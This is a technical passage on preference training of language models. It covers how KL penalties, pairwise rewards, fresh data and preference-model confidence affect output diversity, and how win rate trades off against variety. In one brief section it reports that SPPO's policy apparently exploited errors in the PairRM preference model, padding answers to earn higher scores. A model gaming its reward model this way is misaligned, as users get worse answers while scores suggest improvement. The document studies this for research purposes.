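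Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same model that SPPO started from, with DPO and with SPL at several values of α. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. Embedding distance and disagreement between responses both rose steadily with α, but a language model's ratings of how much the content varied fell again at the highest values. This is good evidence that developers can make outputs more varied without a Nash target. However, *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* found SPL's outputs more varied than RLHF's in most of its tests but not on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

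Tang and colleagues, by contrast, credit a reverse KL penalty with making SPPO's answers more varied. They acknowledge that reverse KL is usually thought to do the opposite, because it allows a policy to concentrate on one of the reference policy's *modes*, or clusters of likely answers, and drop the rest. They argue that a reference policy trained on diverse text has several modes in its high-probability region, and that staying close to it can bring more of them into the trained policy.

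Their loss makes the pull easy to calculate. They estimate the reverse KL penalty from the squared difference log π(y) − log μ(y), with weight 0.5. If the model could fit every response exactly, each round would add the SPPO push to the current log-odds and then shrink their distance from the reference policy's log-odds by a factor of 1.5. Suppose two ideas are equally likely under the reference policy and PairRM's preferences push the log-odds toward one of them by 1 in every round:

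| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Probability of the other idea after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds without a penalty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5% |
| Log-odds with reverse KL, weight 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 1.41 | 20% |

The penalty also limits random drift between equally good answers, because it shrinks the errors from earlier rounds instead of letting them accumulate.

The calculation explains why the penalized policy should lose variety more slowly, but not why its wording became less repetitive from round 1 to round 3, as Tang and colleagues' Self-BLEU scores indicate. In the table, the policy moves farther from the reference policy in every round, so something else probably contributed to the trend. The reference policy, Mistral-7B-Instruct, was already tuned to follow instructions, so it may have had fewer modes than a purely pretrained model.

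The two accounts mostly don't conflict, because they use different baselines. Tang and colleagues compare a penalty with no penalty, while Slocum and colleagues compare the usual penalty with one that has a larger entropy term. In the 60–40 example with a reward, A gets 100% of the output with no penalty, 98% with the usual penalty at β = 0.1, and 60% with SPL at α = 1. The penalty preserves some variety, though very little at its usual strength, so calling it the cause of the collapse is somewhat misleading. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that the pressure toward collapse comes from maximizing expected reward and that the penalty merely opposes it.

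Neither account explains why a stronger KL penalty *lowered* diversity in Kirk and colleagues' summarization tests. The formulas describe the best possible policy, which training may not reach. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a KL penalty can fail during training even in an idealized case with exact gradients. If the penalty is weak enough to let the policy improve substantially, it may not have a strong effect until the probability of the best responses has fallen exponentially. This result does not explain the summarization finding either, but it suggests that the penalty may preserve less diversity in practice than the formulas imply.

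Tang and colleagues' experiment is still the most direct evidence that the penalty causes the gain, because plain SPPO already had a Nash target and the models with more varied outputs added only a penalty. Some theoretical work on Nash-seeking training also supports this explanation. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), which studies the regularized Nash game, notes that the KL term ensures a random policy, given a suitable starting model.

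### Forward and reverse penalties

Since forward KL rises steeply when the policy drops an answer, one might expect a forward KL penalty to prevent collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that its direction matters less than its strength and the relative sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a bound for the forward case. If the best answer's reward exceeds every other by at least Δ, the other answers together get at most

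β · (1 − reference probability of the best answer)/Δ

In the 60–40 example with β = 0.1, B's probability is 11% under a forward KL penalty and 1.7% under reverse KL. At β = 0.01, it is about 1% under forward KL and almost zero under reverse KL. Forward KL therefore concentrates the policy much more slowly as β falls, but one answer still dominates at the weak settings developers use.

Results on trained models differ. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL when training a small Qwen model on mathematics, and suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful for the task. Tang and colleagues found no diversity gain from forward KL, but this may reflect their estimator more than the penalty itself, because the estimator's clipping weakens the penalty where the policy has almost dropped an answer.

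### Pairwise rewards without a diversity bonus

Another possibility is that comparing responses with one another, instead of scoring each separately, keeps answers varied. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on role-playing dialogue. Its method, PPR-GDE, builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt and needs no value model.

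PPR-GDE randomly pairs the sampled responses and asks a judge to compare each pair in both orders. A response that wins both times earns a positive reward, which is smaller for longer winners, and its opponent gets a negative one. Training discards pairs with inconsistent verdicts. A separate diversity term rewards responses whose embeddings are far from the average of their group. Cao and colleagues also removed each component in turn. With ordinary GRPO, this gives every combination of reward and diversity term for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

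| Training | Reward | Diversity term | Clusters of meaning | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 3.28 | 0.67 |
| GRPO | Scalar | No | 1.98 | 0.64 |
| PPR-GDE without the diversity term | Pairwise | No | 1.84 | 0.61 |
| PPR-GDE | Pairwise | Yes | 2.27 | 0.61 |
| PPR-GDE with a scalar reward | Scalar | Yes | 7.67 | 0.75 |

Pairwise rewards alone produced slightly fewer clusters than scalar rewards, so PPR-GDE's advantage over GRPO came from the diversity term. The 7.67 clusters in the last row came with a drop in the model's score for staying in character, from 4.99 to 4.22, so they are not a success for scalar rewards. The diversity term probably outweighed the scalar reward during training, which would be another case of the relative size of the payoffs deciding the result.

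This test is relevant to Nash-seeking training because PPR-GDE compares each response with another sample from the same policy, much as Swamy and colleagues' SPO does. On average, a response with a higher win rate against the policy receives a higher reward. But PPR-GDE also rescales rewards within each group and discards inconsistent verdicts, so it does not solve the Nash game exactly. The gap of 0.14 clusters is small, and a different random seed might reverse it. The result is moderate evidence that pairwise comparison alone does not preserve variety. It provides little evidence about prompts with preference cycles, which Cao and colleagues did not analyze separately.

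### Fresh training data

SPPO draws new responses in each round, whereas ordinary DPO uses a fixed dataset, so a difference in diversity between them could come from the data. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) isolated one aspect of this difference in data, using GRPO training on mathematics. One version updated the model once on each batch of new responses. The other split each batch in half and updated the model once on each half, so the second update used responses from a slightly outdated policy.

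Neither version had a KL penalty, but the one trained only on fresh responses stayed closer to the starting model. It also had higher entropy, even though the other version received a small entropy bonus. The higher entropy did not clearly lead to a wider range of solutions. With 16 attempts per problem, the fresh-data version solved 81.3% of AIME 2024 problems and the other solved 80.0%. On AIME 2025, the fresh-data version solved 62.7% and the other solved 66.7%. Each difference is about one problem in 30 or less.

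*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) takes the opposite view of fresh data, describing online training as more prone to collapse. As the model's answers become less varied, so do the responses it learns from, which narrows the next round further. Both claims could be right because they concern different comparisons. Hao and colleagues varied whether the model reused a recent batch, while *Diverse Preference Optimization* warns about replacing a fixed dataset with the model's own outputs. An SPPO model might therefore lose more variety than a DPO model trained on a diverse fixed dataset, for reasons unrelated to its Nash target.

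Iterative DPO removes much of this problem because it also samples new responses in each round. Tang and colleagues list length-controlled win rates for the iterative-DPO baseline from the SPPO experiments:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 characters |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 characters |

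The win rates of SPPO and iterative DPO were one point apart after the first round and six points apart after the third, so fresh data alone doesn't explain SPPO's higher win rate. If Self-BLEU scores showed that SPPO's outputs were also more diverse, the cause could be either its bounded targets or its moving opponent. A third model would separate these explanations by using SPPO's loss and new samples but comparing each response with a fixed set of answers from the reference policy. If its outputs were as varied as SPPO's, the moving opponent would not be the cause.

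### The preference model

The preference model's confidence also affects how concentrated the policy becomes. If 60% of people prefer A but the preference model predicts 80%, the Nash policy in the opening example answers A 95% of the time instead of 73%, even though the method, coefficient and people's opinions are the same. A reward model fitted to those overconfident judgments would have the same problem.

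The reward model may also become less reliable than the preference model as training proceeds. Munos and colleagues expect a reward model to need complete retraining as the policy changes, while a preference model would need only additional data. If they are right, keeping both models fixed over many rounds could disadvantage RLHF even on prompts where the two methods have the same target.

PairRM's errors may also account for part of the gain from reverse KL. When Tang and colleagues ran SPPO for nine rounds, its length-controlled win rate peaked at 29.2% in round 3 and fell to 22.9% by round 8, while its average answer grew from 1,802 characters in round 1 to 3,402 in round 9. This fits their warning that a policy can exploit PairRM's errors. If PairRM scores a particular opening or layout too highly, SPPO will use it in more answers, which raises Self-BLEU, and a reverse KL penalty that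 keeps the policy close to the reference would limit this repetition. Tang and colleagues also trained models with GPM-8B, a stronger preference model. Measuring Self-BLEU with and without the penalty under both preference models would test this explanation, because the penalty should make less difference when there are fewer errors to exploit.

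## How diversity trades off against win rate

Papers on Nash-seeking training mostly rank models by their win rate against one fixed opponent. This measure can't reward a policy for mixing its answers, and a method that preserved variety might score lower as a result.

### Win rate against a fixed opponent

Suppose the opponent is a fixed policy ν, such as the stored GPT-4 Turbo answers in AlpacaEval. For a given prompt, the win rate is

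P(π ≻ ν) = Σ π(y) · P(y ≻ ν), summed over all responses y

Against a fixed opponent ν, each response y has a win rate P(y ≻ ν) that doesn't depend on the policy π. The policy's win rate is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability π gives each response, so it can't exceed the highest of them. For every prompt, always giving the response with the highest win rate therefore does at least as well as any mixture.

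In the worked example of a cycle, the Nash policy answers A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Against an opponent that always answers C, A wins 30% of the time, B wins 80% and C ties, so the Nash policy wins

1/2 · 0.3 + 1/3 · 0.8 + 1/6 · 0.5 = 0.5

A policy that always answers B wins 80%.

Varying the response lowers the win rate unless all the responses used tie for best. If three answers would beat the opponent 80%, 78% and 76% of the time, choosing evenly among them gives 78%, two points less than always giving the first. The loss is small when all the answers are good, but large when some are poor. AlpacaEval's length correction makes the win rate more complicated than a simple average, but the benchmark still scores only one answer per instruction.

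Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only evaluation that pairwise preference data alone can justify. They require a score to meet two conditions. It must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's response when the model and its opponent each give a single fixed response, and it must weight responses, prompts and opponents by how often they occur. They prove that only win rates meet both conditions, if "win rate" includes scores that apply an increasing function to each preference probability before averaging.

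The second condition already assumes linearity, because it requires the score of a blend of two models to be the same blend of their scores. Diversity measures violate this, since two models that each repeat a different answer have no per-prompt diversity, but an even blend of them does. Variety can still be valuable under the theorem. However, comparison data record choices between single responses, not sets of responses, so the argument for variety has to rest on something else, such as users who ask the same question several times.

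The linearity argument also assumes that the policy can set each response's probability freely. Munos and colleagues give an example where it can't. The preferences follow Bradley–Terry, with rewards of 0 for y₁, log 9 for y₂ and log 2 for y₃, but the policy must give y₁ twice as often as y₂. Maximizing average reward then produces a mixture, with y₁ two-thirds of the time and y₂ one-third. The Nash target, which is the best policy by win rate, always gives y₃ and beats that mixture 50.5% of the time.

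### What the equilibrium guarantees

A Nash policy is useful when the opponent is not fixed in advance. The table gives each policy's win rate in the cyclic example.

| Policy | Against always A | Against always B | Against always C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 60% | 30% | 47% | 30% |
| Always B | 40% | 50% | 80% | 57% | 40% |
| Always C | 70% | 20% | 50% | 47% | 20% |
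| Nash policy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Always answering B gives the highest average win rate, but the Nash policy has the highest minimum win rate. Even with more opponents in the benchmark, some single answer will match or beat every mixture on average, because an average over a fixed pool of opponents is linear in the policy. A mixture can score higher than every single answer only if policies are compared by their lowest win rate.

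*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* measures the distance from the guarantee with the *duality gap*:

gap(π) = max over π' of P(π' ≻ π) − min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

A policy that always answers B has a gap of 60% − 40%, or 20 percentage points, while the Nash policy has a gap of zero. The best single response always does at least as well against a policy as any mix of responses, so testing a policy on one prompt means searching for the response that beats it most often.

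The guarantee also depends on the preference model. The paper bounds the gap under people's true preferences by 3 · ε · C, where ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error and C, the coverage, is 1 divided by the probability of the reference policy's rarest response. With four equally likely responses and an error of 0.05, the bound is 0.6, which would allow some opponent to win 80% of the time. For ordinary text, C is so large that the bound is too large to rule out any win rate. The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

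Lowering the sampling temperature weakens the guarantee too. If the responses in the example are single tokens, a temperature of 0.5 squares their probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the Nash policy becomes 64% A, 29% B and 7% C. An opponent that always answers C then wins 54% of the time. With greedy decoding, the policy always answers A, and the same opponent wins 70% of the time.

### Cross-play

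In cross-play, every model in a set plays against every other, which shows each model's lowest win rate. The original NLHF experiments come close to this: Munos and colleagues compared thirteen trained models and the starting model in pairs. However, their judge was not the preference model used in training, and a policy can be at equilibrium for one set of preferences but not for another. The lowest win rate against a small set of opponents is also only an upper limit on the guaranteed win rate, because a stronger opponent may exist outside the set.

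Tang and colleagues ran a smaller comparison judged by PairRM, which had also supplied their training preferences. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the RSPO model with forward and reverse KL penalties won 57% of comparisons with SPPO, 55% with the Snorkel iterative-DPO model and 50% with SimPO. An exact equilibrium of the PairRM game without a penalty can't lose to any opponent more than half the time, so the SPPO model evidently hadn't reached one after three rounds. Its duality gap was at least 14 points (57% − 43%). RSPO, the better of the two Nash-seeking models, only tied SimPO, a reward-based model, in the game RSPO had trained on.

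Cross-play results are easy to misread, because models can beat one another in a cycle even when responses don't. In another example from Munos and colleagues, responses are the numbers 1 to 9 and the higher number always wins. One policy chooses evenly among 2, 4 and 9, another among 1, 6 and 8, and a third among 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each 5/9 of the time. The Nash policy still always answers 9.

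Averaging over prompts can also hide weaknesses. Suppose a policy loses 70–30 to one opponent on half the prompts and wins 70–30 on the rest, while the results against a second opponent are reversed. The policy averages a 50% win rate against each, but an opponent that combined their strengths would beat it 70% of the time on every prompt. Evaluators could test the policy more strictly by searching for a strong reply to each prompt separately, or by training a new model only to beat it. They would then need fresh comparisons to score the replies they found, since the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

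### SPPO over nine rounds

In Tang and colleagues' replication of SPPO on Mistral-7B, training longer without a penalty did not keep raising the win rate, which it should have done if win rate and diversity simply traded off.

| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.36% | 24.04% | 1,802 |
| 2 | 28.38% | 27.43% | 1,909 |
| 3 | 29.17% | 29.75% | 2,051 |
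| 4 | 28.45% | 30.20% | 2,257 |
| 5 | 27.93% | 30.11% | 2,301 |
| 6 | 28.03% | 30.99% | 2,435 |
| 7 | 25.46% | 28.25% | 2,471 |
| 8 | 22.94% | 28.26% | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.47% | 28.57% | 3,402 |

Between rounds 3 and 9, the length-controlled win rate fell by 4.7 points while answers became two-thirds longer. The raw win rate peaked later, in round 6, and ended only 1.2 points below its round 3 level. Because the judge tends to score longer answers higher, the nearly flat raw win rate suggests that the answers were getting worse for their length.

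Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to the policy exploiting PairRM's errors. Repeated training data may also have contributed, since nine rounds with a third of the prompts in each probably went through the whole set three times.

The paper reports Self-BLEU only for rounds 1 to 3, so its results don't show whether diversity fell along with the win rate. If it did, the round 9 model was worse than the round 3 model on both measures, and anything that limited how far the policy moved could have improved both.

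### Why a penalty can improve both

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, G₁ and G₂, which beat the benchmark's opponent 52% and 50% of the time, and a padded answer that PairRM overrates and wins only 30%. In the table, variety is the probability that two samples differ.

| Policy | G₁ | G₂ | Padded answer | Win rate | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
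| Trained without a penalty | 5% | 5% | 90% | 32% | 19% |
| Trained with a penalty | 35% | 35% | 30% | 45% | 67% |
| Even mix of the good answers | 50% | 50% | 0% | 51% | 50% |
| Always G₁ | 100% | 0% | 0% | 52% | 0% |

The penalty raises both win rate and variety because the policy trained without it had concentrated on a poor answer. The trade-off appears only on the *frontier*, the set of policies that can't improve on one measure without losing on the other. Moving from the penalized policy to the even mix raises the win rate and lowers variety, as does moving from the even mix to G₁ alone.

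The linearity argument implies that this trade-off always exists at the top of the frontier, unless several answers tie for best. But a small drop in win rate can bring a large gain in variety. For example, if a model always outputs G₁, moving 10% of the probability to G₂ lowers its win rate by 0.2 points and creates an 18% chance that two samples differ.

A penalty could also help by keeping a supply of different answers to learn from. Zhang and Ranganath prove a result of this kind for a simpler method, which samples pairs from a model and fine-tunes it on the preferred responses. If training succeeds exactly, the new model's win rate over the old one is

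1/2 + 2 · Var(w),

where w is a response's win rate against the old model and the variance is over the old model's own responses, averaged over prompts. If those win rates have a standard deviation of 0.2, one round gives a 58% win rate, and at 0.1 it gives 52%. A collapsed policy has no variance and can't improve. The same logic should apply to SPPO, but only variety in quality helps in this way. Ten equally good answers leave nothing to select.

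Optimization difficulties may matter even when the preference signal is perfect. Zhang and Ranganath fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using the same judge for training and evaluation. Directly maximizing the win rate over the starting model produced win rates of 65.3%, 66.4%, 68.4% and 45.1% for penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. In theory the weakest penalty should have given the highest win rate, but a weight of 0.1 did. Across all variants, the drop in loss during training predicted the win rate better than the penalty weight or the choice of payoff did. They didn't measure output diversity.

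Tang and colleagues found that a reverse KL penalty improved both Self-BLEU and win rate, which suggests that plain SPPO was well below the frontier. This result doesn't measure the trade-off on the frontier. Among their penalized models, the one with the most varied wording had a length-controlled win rate about a point below the best one's, a difference that could easily be noise. Scores from ArmoRM, a separate reward model, also hint at a trade-off. Doubling the reverse KL weight from 0.5 to 1 lowered the average score from 0.718 to 0.715, just below SPPO's 0.716. Tang and colleagues varied the strength of several penalties but plotted only win rate and length against it, so the point at which more variety starts to lower quality is unknown.

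### Diversity among acceptable answers

A different approach is to count variety only among answers that are good enough. Shypula and colleagues call this *effective semantic diversity*. For K responses to a prompt, it is

number of different meanings among the valid responses / K

This score rises when a policy splits its probability between two valid answers, whereas win rate against a fixed opponent does not. It also doesn't reward gibberish, as embedding distance does.

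The researchers' main test used 108 open-ended programming tasks, adapted from competition problems by removing the goal and keeping only the description of the input. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and always returned something, and programs with identical outputs counted as one. The researchers tested 19 models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families with three prompt styles, and compared models that shared a base model but differed in training. The table gives the differences from models trained only on examples, in standard deviations. The last row uses the pairwise version of the score.

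| Measure | All preference-tuned models | Models tuned with PPO or GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid programs | +0.97 | +3.19 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +2.49 |
| Lexical diversity | −0.83 | −1.20 |
| Embedding distance | −1.86 | −2.29 |
| Semantic diversity among valid programs only | −1.31 | −3.12 |

Preference-tuned models varied their wording less, and their valid programs duplicated one another more often. They still produced more distinct valid programs in total, because many more of their programs worked. Suppose a model writes 32 programs before tuning, and 16 are valid, including 12 distinct ones. Its score is 12/32, or 38%. If 28 of 32 are valid after tuning, including 16 distinct ones, the score rises to 50%, even though the share of duplicates among valid programs has risen from 25% to 43%. Shypula and colleagues attribute the gain to more high-quality outputs,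 not to greater diversity among them.

The gain should therefore shrink where nearly every answer is already acceptable. If 95% of a model's travel suggestions are fine before preference training, raising that to 99% adds little, and more duplicates would leave users with fewer distinct suggestions. The validity test is also lenient, since a program that returns a constant passes. Shypula and colleagues also report higher effective diversity for creative writing, but in that evaluation a language model scored both the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair.

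The strongest results depend on few models. Only the Tulu 3 series had matching versions with and without reinforcement learning, so the right-hand column compares three pairs of models under three prompt styles. For DPO alone, effective diversity was 0.39 standard deviations higher than for example-trained models, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The 19 models included base models, models trained on examples, and models tuned with DPO, PPO or GRPO, but none was Nash-trained. The study shows that reward-based training can raise the number of distinct usable answers, so a Nash-seeking method has to beat that result, not just avoid collapse. A mixed equilibrium may do well on this measure because all the answers it uses have the same win rate against the policy, so none should be much worse than the others by the preference model's standards. Answers that vary because of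 a KL penalty need not have equal win rates.

### Drawing a quality–diversity curve

Plotting many settings of each method can show whether one is better or just sits at a different point on the same trade-off, which a single pair of scores can't show. *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka, 2026) sampled 10 responses to each of 500 inputs at eleven temperatures from 0 to 2. On translation and summarization with 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, quality stayed fairly stable up to a temperature of 1 and fell sharply above it, while diversity generally kept rising. A comparison at one temperature could fall in either range.

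*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compares ordinary GRPO with DARLING, a method that rewards quality and diversity together, at five temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. On Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, DARLING's whole curve lay above GRPO's on both axes. Reward-based training can therefore also improve both measures when the baseline leaves room for improvement.

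Sweeping the temperature alone isn't enough. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) measures diversity as recall, roughly the share of real text that a model can produce, and finds that raising the temperature often reduces it. A higher temperature can shift probability from real text to incoherent text. The paper recommends training for coverage first and adjusting the temperature afterward.

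Penalty strength and temperature also do different things. The exact RLHF policy is proportional to μ(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Multiplying β by T, or applying a temperature T to whole responses, gives

stronger penalty: μ(y) · exp(r(y)/(βT))
higher temperature: μ(y)^(1/T) · exp(r(y)/(βT))

Both weaken the reward's influence, but only the temperature flattens the reference policy, as the separate entropy weight in Soft Preference Learning does. In practice, sampling applies temperature to each token, so this is only approximate for longer texts.

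A full comparison of SPPO with iterative DPO would train each method at, say, five penalty weights and sample every model at five temperatures. With 16 responses to each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, that would make 644,000 responses. Each combination of penalty weight and temperature would give one point per method on a plot of quality against diversity, and each method's outermost points would form its curve. Evaluators could then compare the two methods' diversity at equal quality.

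Blending models can also fill in the curve. Choosing at random between two models for each response gives exactly the average of their win rates against a fixed opponent, and at least the average of their embedding distances. A model that falls below the line between two others is therefore no better than a random mix of those two.

*Control the Temperature* (2025) summarizes a curve by the area under it, counting diversity only among correct answers. Sumita and colleagues use the *hypervolume*, the area of the region that is better than a chosen reference point and worse than at least one of a method's points on both axes. They estimate its uncertainty by resampling the inputs 10,000 times. Either measure can hide the fact that two curves cross, so the plot should be reported with it.

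The choice of quality measure matters most for Nash-trained models. In the cyclic example, two samples from the Nash policy differ 61% of the time, while two samples from a policy that always answers B never differ. The Nash policy's win rate is 30 points lower than the always-B policy's against an opponent that always answers C, but its lowest win rate against any opponent is 10 points higher. An even mix of A, B and C is more diverse still, at 67%, but its lowest win rate is 43%, so the trade-off returns when a policy is more diverse than the equilibrium.
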